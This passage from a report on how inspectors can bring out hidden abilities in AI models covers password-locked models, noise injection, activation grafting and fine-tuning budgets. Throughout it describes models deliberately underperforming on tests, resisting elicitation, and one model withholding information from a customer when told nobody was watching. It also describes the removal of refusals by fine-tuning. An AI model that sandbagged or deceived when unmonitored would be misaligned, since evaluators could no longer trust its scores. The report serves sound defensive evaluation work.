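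The 4% figure for a chance of 1 in 10,000 is also optimistic, because one good answer is not enough. It would be one of 64 training examples in its round, and the other 63 would be mistakes. If it turned up in round 49, there would be almost no time left to build on it. The chance that the curve looks flat is therefore higher than the chance that every attempt misses.

If all 32,000 of an inspector's attempts fail, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that the average chance of a good answer during the run was below about 1 in 10,700, provided that the grader recognises good answers. This limits how often the model shows the ability, but it doesn't limit how well the model could do the task. For example, a password-locked model may almost never give a good answer without the password but give one nearly every time with it.

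Raising *p*, the chance that an attempt gives a good answer, usually takes fewer resources than making more attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some locked models on a few answers from Pythia 7B, a mediocre model, before starting reinforcement learning, and this often reached high scores in fewer steps. They found it best to stop the fine-tuning earlier than scores on held-out problems would suggest. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that also needed training on examples before it produced anything well-formed enough to grade. If a warm-up like this raised the chance of a good answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, 32,000 attempts would yield about 32 successes instead of probably none. So specialists who can't write expert answers may still help by writing passable ones.

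A model may also keep *p* low on purpose. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to hold back could resist reward-based elicitation, and tested training on examples as one possible remedy.

### When nobody can mark the answers

Reinforcement learning fails if the inspector can't tell good answers from bad ones, which may happen when the task is beyond human ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model without outside labels, and claims to match or exceed training with human supervision on various tasks. If that held for dangerous abilities, an inspector could elicit them without specialists.

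*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests prompting methods and methods that read a model's internal activity on data sets built to include realistic difficulties. All of them did worse when the data contained a conspicuous feature other than truth, because a method that looks for a strong pattern can find the wrong one. Some also struggled with unbalanced data sets, and they were often overconfident on questions with no factual answer. Combining several methods helped a little. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been overoptimistic because they used idealised data, and that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct answers to compare against. An inspector would then report a low score without knowing that the method had failed.

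### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that involves no training. They add a small random number to each weight and test the model again. This should only lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but in a sandbagging model the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability, and so raise the score. They tried 100 noise strengths, with five sets of random numbers for each, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The method still needs a test with known answers, but nobody has to write out good solutions.

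The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. In one case, Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on 30 arithmetic word problems, but it came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It scored 66.6%, while two noisy copies scored 100%. The copies' scores are unlikely to be luck, since a model that gets two-thirds of its answers right would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries. They warned that harder tasks might depend on more fragile abilities, which noise would damage along with the sandbagging.

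Later tests were less encouraging. The evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tried a version of the method after their game. Noise sometimes raised Cedar's scores, by up to a quarter on the reasoning puzzles and science questions, but the evaluators judged the method unreliable. It could not distinguish sandbagging from an honest model's ordinary underperformance, and it needed many runs, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, noise recovered 0 to 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on eleven password-locked models.

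Some of the disagreement may come from how each paper measures improvement. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the score, but if the model's full ability is 80%, the noise has recovered only 13% of what was hidden. The cause of the underperformance also seems to matter. Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise raised the average score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 27% to 56% when a prompt had told it to underperform. The two ordinary password-locked Mistral models, whose underperformance was in the weights, scored only about 16% with noise, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-way multiple choice. An inspector can try noise on a short test with little compute, but learns almost nothing if the score doesn't improve.

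### Editing the model's internal signals

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) starts by recording the activations for about 40 questions in two states, one in which the model answers honestly and one in which it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v* in each layer. The method then changes each activation vector *h* to

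*h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv*

Here *h · v* measures how far the current activations lie along the direction, and *t* is the average of that measurement in the honest state. The edit replaces the current value with *t* and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. A search picks five layers to edit by checking how closely the edited model's answers match the honest model's.

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions. A figure above 100% means the edited model did slightly better than the unlocked one. Fine-tuning did about as well. In the two models where the researchers tried using fewer recordings, recordings of only two questions in each state recovered 97% of the gap, and recordings of five questions recovered all of it.

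In one small Qwen model, the average value along *v* was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way from one to the other, then rose sharply. An edit that pushes the activations in the right direction but not far enough therefore has almost no effect, which helps explain why cruder edits had failed. An inspector could easily mistake the lack of effect for evidence that the model has no hidden abilities.

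The most attractive result for an inspector is that the direction depends little on the subject. A direction from grade-school science questions closed about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous biology. In principle, an inspector could bring out knowledge of a dangerous protocol without handling any demonstration of it.

Grafting needs a recording of the model in its honest state, and the paper's recording was made with the password, which the inspector does not have. With a reference made without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. Telling the model to underperform and recording the contrast with its normal behaviour doesn't help either, because directions found this way recovered nothing from models with a trained-in lock. The paper acknowledges that it does not solve the problem of finding an honest reference. Grafting is therefore a very efficient way to exploit a small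 sign of honesty once someone has found it.

Grafting also failed on models with circuit-breaking, an extra training step that scrambles the internal signals whenever the password is missing. On the researchers' own circuit-broken model, grafting slightly lowered the score, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password. Fine-tuning did much better on one of the sturdier Mistral models in the earlier tests, so it does not always fail, but here nearly everything the researchers tried failed to recover much of an ability they knew the model had.

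They also found that scores on such models can overstate how much ability has been recovered. On a circuit-broken model released by another team, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%. An inspector who needs to know whether a model can write a working protocol should therefore test it by having it write one.

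Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a different internal sign of underperformance. They ran four models on 400 exam questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with incentives to answer incorrectly, and recorded the output of every attention head. They linked heads whose outputs rose and fell together, then sorted the heads into groups. In every model, and with all four ways of grouping, heads had fewer links within their groups when the model was underperforming. The researchers chose the heads that lost the most links and set their output to zero at the last token before the answer. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off randomly chosen heads, and lowered the score by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

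Switching off heads needs no demonstrations and no training, but its gains varied widely. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was instructed to underperform, switching off heads, combined with five solved examples in the prompt, raised its score from 20% to 47%. On the ordinary password-locked models, it added at most about 1.5 points to what prompting already achieved. Training small corrections to the heads worked much better than fine-tuning on those models, but not clearly better than five solved examples in the prompt, and it too needs correct demonstrations.

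### Changing what the model believes about the test

If a model underperforms because it expects a high score to have bad consequences, the inspector could try to change that expectation. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on fictional documents that presented a claim as true, such as that a company's monitoring system was out of order. A model may dismiss such a claim as an obvious trap when it appears in a prompt, but is more likely to believe it after training on documents that support it.

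Most of their experiments tested misbehaviour rather than ability. In one, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant with a hidden goal that the researchers had put in its instructions. When it saw a notice that nobody was monitoring the conversation, it withheld important information from the customer in 11% of cases before the document training and 90% afterwards.

In the sandbagging experiment, the researchers taught Kimi that a high score on a set of data-analysis questions would count against it. Before the training, Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions that carried this warning, and often doubted the warning. Afterwards it underperformed on 96% of them. It never underperformed on the same questions without the warning. The training showed that Kimi was willing to sandbag, but it lowered the scores and recovered no hidden ability. An inspector would instead want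 documents that persuade the model that a high score is harmless, which this experiment did not test.

Haroen and colleagues say that a null result does not show that a model has no hidden abilities, since the documents may not have changed its beliefs, or may have changed the wrong ones. The training also often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add a training step to limit the damage. An inspector who skipped that step could lower the score they were trying to raise. A password lock works whatever the model believes about the test, so training on documents would probably do little to recover abilities locked this way.

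## Telling a recovered ability from a newly taught one

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's biology score from 20 to 85. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model something new. Password locks avoid this ambiguity, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, where fine-tuning undid safety training, it was not necessarily clear whether the fine-tuning elicited hidden abilities or re-introduced them.

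The change in score has at least three parts:

*F − P = recovered + taught − damaged*

The recovered part includes mundane changes, such as the model now finishing its answers in a form the marker can read. The damaged part is any ability the training impaired. The inspector observes only the left-hand side of the equation, and how much the split matters depends on the agreement.

If the agreement bans having the ability now, the inspector has to estimate *L*, the model's best score with any reasonable prompt, and so must subtract whatever the week of training taught. If it bans being close to the ability, the inspector has to estimate *T(B)*, the best score the owner could reach with a training budget *B*. What the model learned in training then counts as evidence, because the owner could repeat the inspector's week. But the inspector should also give a public model the same week of training.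 If that model reaches 85 too, the score is due to the inspector's demonstrations, and every state with some chips and the same demonstrations is equally close to the ability.

### How much one demonstration can carry

The training loss on a demonstration roughly measures how much information a model can get from it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss summed over its tokens gives that amount in bits. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token demonstration a probability of about one quarter, each token carries about 2 bits and the whole demonstration about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes.

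Compare this with what the model needs to know. To answer a four-option question correctly with probability *q*, it needs at least this many bits about the answer:

*2 − H(q) − (1 − q) log₂ 3*

*H(q)* is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *q*. Guessing (*q* = 0.25) needs no information, and *q* = 0.8 needs 0.96 bits per question. A pool of 10,000 independent questions therefore needs 9,600 bits, nearly five times what the demonstration holds. Even a perfectly efficient code of that length could raise the average score only to about 50%, and a worked answer to one biology question is much less efficient than that. So if one demonstration takes a model from 25% to 80% on questions drawn at random from such a pool, the weights must already have held most of the knowledge.

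This argument requires a large pool of questions. With a pool of only 100, 96 bits would be enough, and the demonstration could in principle contain every answer. An inspector who wants to use the argument should therefore fix the training data before drawing Friday's questions from a pool much larger than 100.

The answers also have to be independent of one another. The tic-tac-toe test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* fails this condition completely, because the opponent always made the same moves. A player who moves first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 possible sequences of moves, so fewer than ten bits are enough to specify one that wins every game. A laboratory protocol probably lies somewhere between this case and full independence. A model might know every step but one, and a demonstration that happened to contain the missing step would then teach it something new in very few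 bits and raise its score on every question that depends on that step.

The argument also weakens as the training set grows. At the same rate, 512 demonstrations would hold about a million bits, enough to encode a good deal of biological knowledge.

### Testing on facts the training did not supply

An inspector with a larger training set can instead choose test questions that the training data cannot help with. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test for models whose developers had tried to delete certain knowledge. They collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two sets, *T* and *V*. They then retrained the model on *T* and tested it on *V*. Because the facts in *T* give no information about those in *V*, a model that has lost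 the facts should stay near chance on *V*. If the model still stores them, retraining on *T* may also restore its ability to answer questions about *V*.

Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions in *T* and 157 in *V*. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the retrained model's score on *V* by the score of the original model, which had never undergone deletion, after the same retraining. For knowledge the model had learned in its main training run, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every deletion method they tried that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact.

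The ratio is slightly inflated because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%, which is roughly 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. That is still far more than the retraining could have taught if the facts were independent.

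Deeb and Roger checked independence directly for one of their data sets, which paired invented names with random years of birth. They retrained a model that had never seen any of these birthdays on *T*. Its best score on *V* across several settings was 31.2%, which is 6 points above chance and close to their margin of error of up to 5.5 points. They could not run the same check on facts from the main training run, because there is no copy of Llama 3 that missed only those facts in training. For these data sets, independence depends on how they chose the questions.

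In the biology example, the inspector's specialists would write several hundred questions about arbitrary details, train the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. A high score on the test might be the most convincing evidence the inspector could offer that the model already knew the subject. But the test covers only facts. Deeb and Roger say it does not work for a capability such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. Giving expert help with a protocol is partly a skill of this kind.

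A negative result is also less informative than a positive one. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, since retraining on some facts would then not uncover the others. They did try one selective case, in which they trained a model to hide certain birthdays but still give others. Its score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised its score on the rest to 83%.

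### Sharp gains where nobody hid anything

In 2025 several groups found that very small amounts of training could greatly raise the scores of ordinary models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning collected from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems.

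The AIME result is less certain than it looks because the test has only 30 questions. The model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and if the two scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The MATH500 gain is smaller but much more certain.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this result to show that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights. Some of the evidence supports this. A grader judged only 53.6% of the training answers correct, so the model is very unlikely to have improved by absorbing the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted the wrong answers because they wanted to convey a way of reasoning. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over training on the chosen 1,000.

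But the information argument is not much help here, because the training set could hold as much information as a thick textbook. If each of the thousand pieces of reasoning ran to 4,000 tokens at one bit per token, the set would hold 4 million bits. The choice of examples also mattered, because sets chosen at random, or only for length or variety, did around 30% worse on AIME on average. If the model had needed only a small push, a random thousand examples should have worked about as well. A reasonable guess is that the training taught a habit of reasoning at length and checking the work, which let the model use mathematics it already knew. An agreement would have to define whether that counts as having the ability beforehand.

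Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, went further and trained on a single problem. This raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

Most of their follow-up experiments trained on a different single problem, which gave a similar gain. It asks for the speed of the wind given its pressure on a sail. The untrained model could nearly solve it already: 57.8% of its attempts gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place (the answer key has 12.8). Training on this algebra problem also raised the number theory score from 24.2% to 79.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that one example adds almost no knowledge and that the ability was already in the model. The rewards do add some information beyond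 the text of the problem, since each training step scored 1,024 attempts, but all of those attempts were at the same problem.

Much of what the training recovered was the ability to finish an answer in the expected format, rather than reasoning. Before training, only about 60% of the model's MATH500 answers put a final result in the box where the marking program looks for it. Up to about 40% of its responses ended in repeated text, which could keep it from reaching an answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving any readable final answer, right or wrong, its score reached 65.4%. They report that format fixing also explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full set of problems, so the criticism applies well beyond their own experiment. A second model, which looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, gave nearly the same scores as the marking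 program, so the trained model was producing more correct answers, not just moving them into the box.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. Sharp gains from tiny training signals may therefore be partly specific to the Qwen mathematics models.

Prompting can also help tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B a prompt containing the sail problem and a solution the model itself had generated. Without any training, its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training. A solved problem about a sail does not teach number theory or geometry, so by the definition Greenblatt and colleagues use, the model already had most of the ability. With the four examples from Qwen's official evaluation, it scored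 only 59.2%, so an inspector who relied on those would have underestimated the model.

An inspector can also test for the ability by letting the untrained model try each question many times. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning gradually fall behind their untrained versions as more attempts are allowed. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. The questions can't be multiple choice, because sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time.

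### Training on wrong answers

If a model improves after training on wrong answers, the answers cannot have taught it the subject. Wang and colleagues changed the rewarded answer to the sail problem and also tried removing the reward. The table gives MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Wang and colleagues took each training score from a run's best checkpoint but chose that checkpoint in slightly different ways, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

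| What the researchers did | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 |
| Put the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0 |
| Rewarded the answer key's 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Rewarded the more accurate 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Rewarded 4, a wrong answer the model can learn to give | 57.0 |
| Rewarded a large number the model never guesses | 64.4 |
| Gave no reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4 |
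| Rewarded any readable final answer | 65.4 |

Even with no information about correctness, the model gained about 27 to 29 of the total 37 to 39 points. The other 10 or so depended on a roughly correct answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonus for varied output also works by fixing the format, but they leave a rigorous analysis for later.

An inspector could run a similar control by shuffling the answers among the biology questions. If the score still rises from 20 to 60, the weights already held most of the ability behind the rise. If the score does not rise, the inspector learns very little, because a real lock may open only for correct answers, and because supervised training on wrong answers teaches the model to give wrong answers. The second problem is smaller in reinforcement learning if the model never produces the wrong answer, which is presumably why the answer 4 did more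 harm than the unguessable number.

### The shape of the learning curve

Recovery tends to be fast and then level off. Password-locked models, for example, recovered most of their performance after one demonstration. When a model learns new facts, its score should instead rise with the number of facts the training covers. In the run on the sail problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% at the start, 53.8% after 20 steps, 69.8% after 60, 70.4% after 500 and 74.0% after 1,860. About 89% of the gain came in the first 60 steps, or 3% of the training. The share of answers in the right format also rose over those steps, from 60% to 97%. The slower gain in score afterwards might be new learning or more recovery.

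Deeb and Roger explain why the learning curve alone cannot show whether fine-tuning recovered an ability or taught it. There is no reliable baseline for how many steps or examples a model would need if the knowledge were gone, so an inspector cannot judge what counts as fast. Developers can also deliberately slow fine-tuning down, which would make recovery look like new learning. An inspector could build a baseline by inventing a fictional protocol of similar difficulty and recording how quickly the same model learns it. This baseline would be imperfect because the specialists would have to guess what counts as similar difficulty.

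### A comparison model

The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that is not hiding any ability and measure its gain, as the blue team did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. But the team's reference model was small and often started from quite a different score than the suspected models. The starting score affects how much a model can gain, since one that starts at 75 out of 100 cannot gain 30 points, but one that starts at 20 may do so just by following instructions better. The comparison model should resemble the inspected one in size, training and starting score. The inspector's own country may have such a model. The owner may also offer one, but then the inspector has to trust that the owner has not tampered with it.

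Suppose the inspected model's score rises from 20 to 85 percent, and the comparison model's rises from 22 to 70 percent after training on the same demonstrations. The inspected model gained 65 points and the comparison model 48, and ordinary improvement and teaching do not obviously explain the 17-point gap. If each of the four scores comes from 100 fresh questions, the standard error of that gap is about 8 points, so the gap is only about two standard errors. The two models may also differ in how easily they learn, which could explain part of the gap.

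### Which way the error runs

These controls all subtract points from Friday's score. An inspector who wants an upper bound can use the full score, *F*. If the training taught the model something, *F* is higher than anything the model could have done on Monday, and a bound based on it overstates the danger. That error is on the cautious side, although *F* can still be too low if the training missed a hidden ability. But overstating the danger hurts honest owners. If the inspector's demonstrations can teach the protocol to any capable model within a week, an honest owner of such a model could not get a true declaration certified under an agreement that bans only having the ability now.

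If the gain is instead used to accuse the owner of hiding an ability, every newly taught point wrongly counts as concealment. Training on a single problem doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score, although nobody had hidden anything. In an inspection, the controls would have correctly shown that most of the gain came from ability the model already had, but not that anyone had concealed it. To show concealment, an inspector needs other evidence, such as records of how the owner trained the model.

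## How much more a larger fine-tuning budget brings out

Several of the training runs described so far were tiny. Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked a password-locked model in about one GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour), and the s1 run took about seven. An inspector with eight chips and a week has at most 1,344 GPU-hours. If the agreement covers *T(B)*, what the owner could reach with further training, the inspector needs to know how much more a run hundreds of times larger would bring out.

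The one-demonstration results suggest that a small fine-tuning run often brings out most of an ability the weights already support. A small run is a much worse guide to the abilities an owner could add. The evidence comes from one test with a large budget that found little, one with a very small budget that found a lot, and cases where developers trained existing models much further.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b

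In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with about 117 billion parameters. Because anyone could then train the model further and OpenAI could not withdraw it, the company tried before the release to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this procedure malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

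OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used the software and methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. This is about as close as any published test comes to an owner measuring *T(B)* for its own model.

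Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The team then trained for skill in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The biology run used public question sets on graduate-level biology, hazardous biology and chemistry, cloning and laboratory protocols. OpenAI added in-house sets, including one on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Early experiments had shown that debugging protocols was the skill furthest below expert level, so the researchers had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss-120b to find them. They also trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because browsing had raised biology scores in earlier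 work.

The table gives the four main biology tests. The expert scores and most of the outcomes come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Task | Expert score (%) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20 | Above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how and troubleshooting | 80 for the experts' most common answer, 63 for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
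| ProtocolQA | Short answers on what went wrong in 108 published protocols | 54 for the experts' consensus, 42 for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4 for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The released version scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat the experts on that test but still scored below them on debugging protocols, the skill the researchers had built extra data for.

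OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which uses a slightly later version of gpt-oss-120b, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well. The differences from other open-weight models were also small. The fine-tuned model was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within noise of Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking on Gryphon Free Response. It clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so did gpt-oss-120b before the extra training.

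SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not raise the biology scores further. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. Refusals take little compute to remove, so an inspector with a modest budget might have achieved much of the same gain. However, the researchers do not report a smaller run for comparison or say how many GPU-hours the large one used.

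### Why the hacking scores hardly moved

For the cyber run, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break a code or a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no difficulty rating. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites that gave away solutions. The researchers used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

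The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on the professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts it 3 percentage points below o3. The final tests also included five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where the model has to plan an attack and carry it through many steps. Every model, including o3, scored zero on all five unless it received hints. (The model card says that hints did not help either.)

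Removing refusals and training with a browser, the two changes that had raised the biology scores most, did little on the hacking tasks. Removing refusals had nothing to change because the original model never refused these tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues also tried methods other than reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on successful attempts by a precursor to o3, first as written and then reworded by gpt-oss-120b to be closer to its own output. Neither version helped. Asking the model to propose several next steps and choose the best one brought only minor gains. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's level.

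More attempts helped slowly. The main score already counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. To estimate how far this could go, the researchers fitted the formula

*pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))*

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance of success per attempt, and *α* adjusts for repeated attempts failing in similar ways. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

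### What the test leaves out

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The rivals' scores come from models without that extra training, and in some tests without a browser, so they understate what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss-120b appear to add more to what was already available than it did. That error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's decision, but an inspector who wants to know how much fine-tuning improves models in general gets only one example.

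The test also left out AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI tracks. Wallace and colleagues justify this by saying that the model was not close to the High threshold there, and that it had already trained on so many software and research tasks that further fine-tuning was unlikely to add much. They did not measure how much it would add.

The researchers list other ways in which they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. The training sets were small and had gaps, with plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, and other teams had done better by splitting a hacking task among several cooperating agents. The researchers also did not try to restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training set.

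OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It declined to apply stronger scaffolding (the software around the model that supplies tools and manages its attempts) to every test, because it expected little gain. Yet the model card also says that the hacking scores OpenAI reached with this budget are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

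### What 8 GPU-hours bought

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker with a much smaller budget, 8 GPU-hours costing less than $36, could raise a model's score on a hacking benchmark by more than 40%. If that held for fine-tuning in general, an inspector with a week would be in a strong position to bound what a model can do.

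The 40% relative gain is correct, but most of it did not come from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion weights, was tested on 36 challenges from a high-school competition. Its baseline score was 58%, or about 21 challenges solved, so a 40% relative gain brings it to about 81%, or about 29 challenges. The baseline counted a single attempt at each challenge. In the best result, the model could try again after each failure, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

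Wei and colleagues compared five ways of spending the same budget. The best was to have the model read its latest failed attempt, rewrite its own instructions and try again, up to 15 times within the 8 hours. Simply repeating the task did less well, although the budget allowed up to 33 attempts. Neither method changes the model's weights.

The researchers also had the model attempt 54 practice challenges once each, then fine-tuned it on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through this data, it did better than the original model on new challenges. The procedure took 7.1 GPU-hours, 4.3 for training and the rest for collecting attempts and testing. After ten passes, it did better on single attempts at the practice challenges, but its answers became more alike, so extra attempts helped it less. An inspector who trains for longer and then allows many attempts may therefore find less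 capability than one who stops training earlier.

On this evidence, an inspector with few chips should add attempts and improve the instructions before training the model. But this works only on tasks that can be restarted after a failure. If a failed attempt locks an account, for example, the inspector has one try, and training in advance becomes more valuable.

At the price Wei and colleagues paid, about $4.50 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's seven-figure budget would buy roughly 220,000 to 2.2 million GPU-hours. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million. The simulated attacker could therefore have used between about a tenth of the original training compute and roughly the same amount, on a budget at least 27,000 times what Wei and colleagues spent.

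The test with the smaller budget still found the larger gain, partly because Qwen2.5-Coder started further from its best, with simple instructions and one attempt per challenge. OpenAI started with a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and its baseline allowed 12 attempts per challenge. How much a given budget adds depends on how many easy improvements have already been made.

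### A developer's own further training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed how much an owner can get out of a model that has had only its main training. Its paper on the reasoning model R1, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any demonstrations. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself, which had some demonstrations and more reinforcement learning, reached 79.8%.

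The run without demonstrations used 512 GPUs for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. The rest of the work on R1 brought the total to about 147,000, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is a small amount of compute for a model's owner, but an inspector with 1,000 GPU-hours could have done only about two hours of the run without demonstrations.

Measuring from 15.6% also overstates the gain from reasoning training. DeepSeek's ordinary chat version of V3 already scored 39.2% on the same competition, so about a third of the distance from 15.6% to R1's score did not need that training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rest a small run could have recovered. It was probably a good deal, judging by s1, in which a few GPU-hours of training on worked reasoning nearly doubled a different model's score on this competition.

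### Further training on another company's model

If an owner publishes a model's weights, *T(B)* depends on the budget of anyone who can download them. In 2026, for example, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

Cursor trained it in two phases. It continued the main training on a large body of text that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning to realistic programming tasks with the same tools that its customers' models use. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote, in a post that Dataconomy reprinted, that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model went into the base model. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute on further training as Moonshot had used to train the base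 model.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, by Moonshot's own account | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The measured gain depends a lot on who tested the base model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points above Cursor's result for Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 above Moonshot's. Some of the apparent new ability is probably a better fit between the model and Cursor's software. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored about 11 points above even Moonshot's result. The largest gain, 25 points on CursorBench, is also the hardest to check, because Cursor made that benchmark from its own engineers' work and no outside score for Kimi K2.5 exists.

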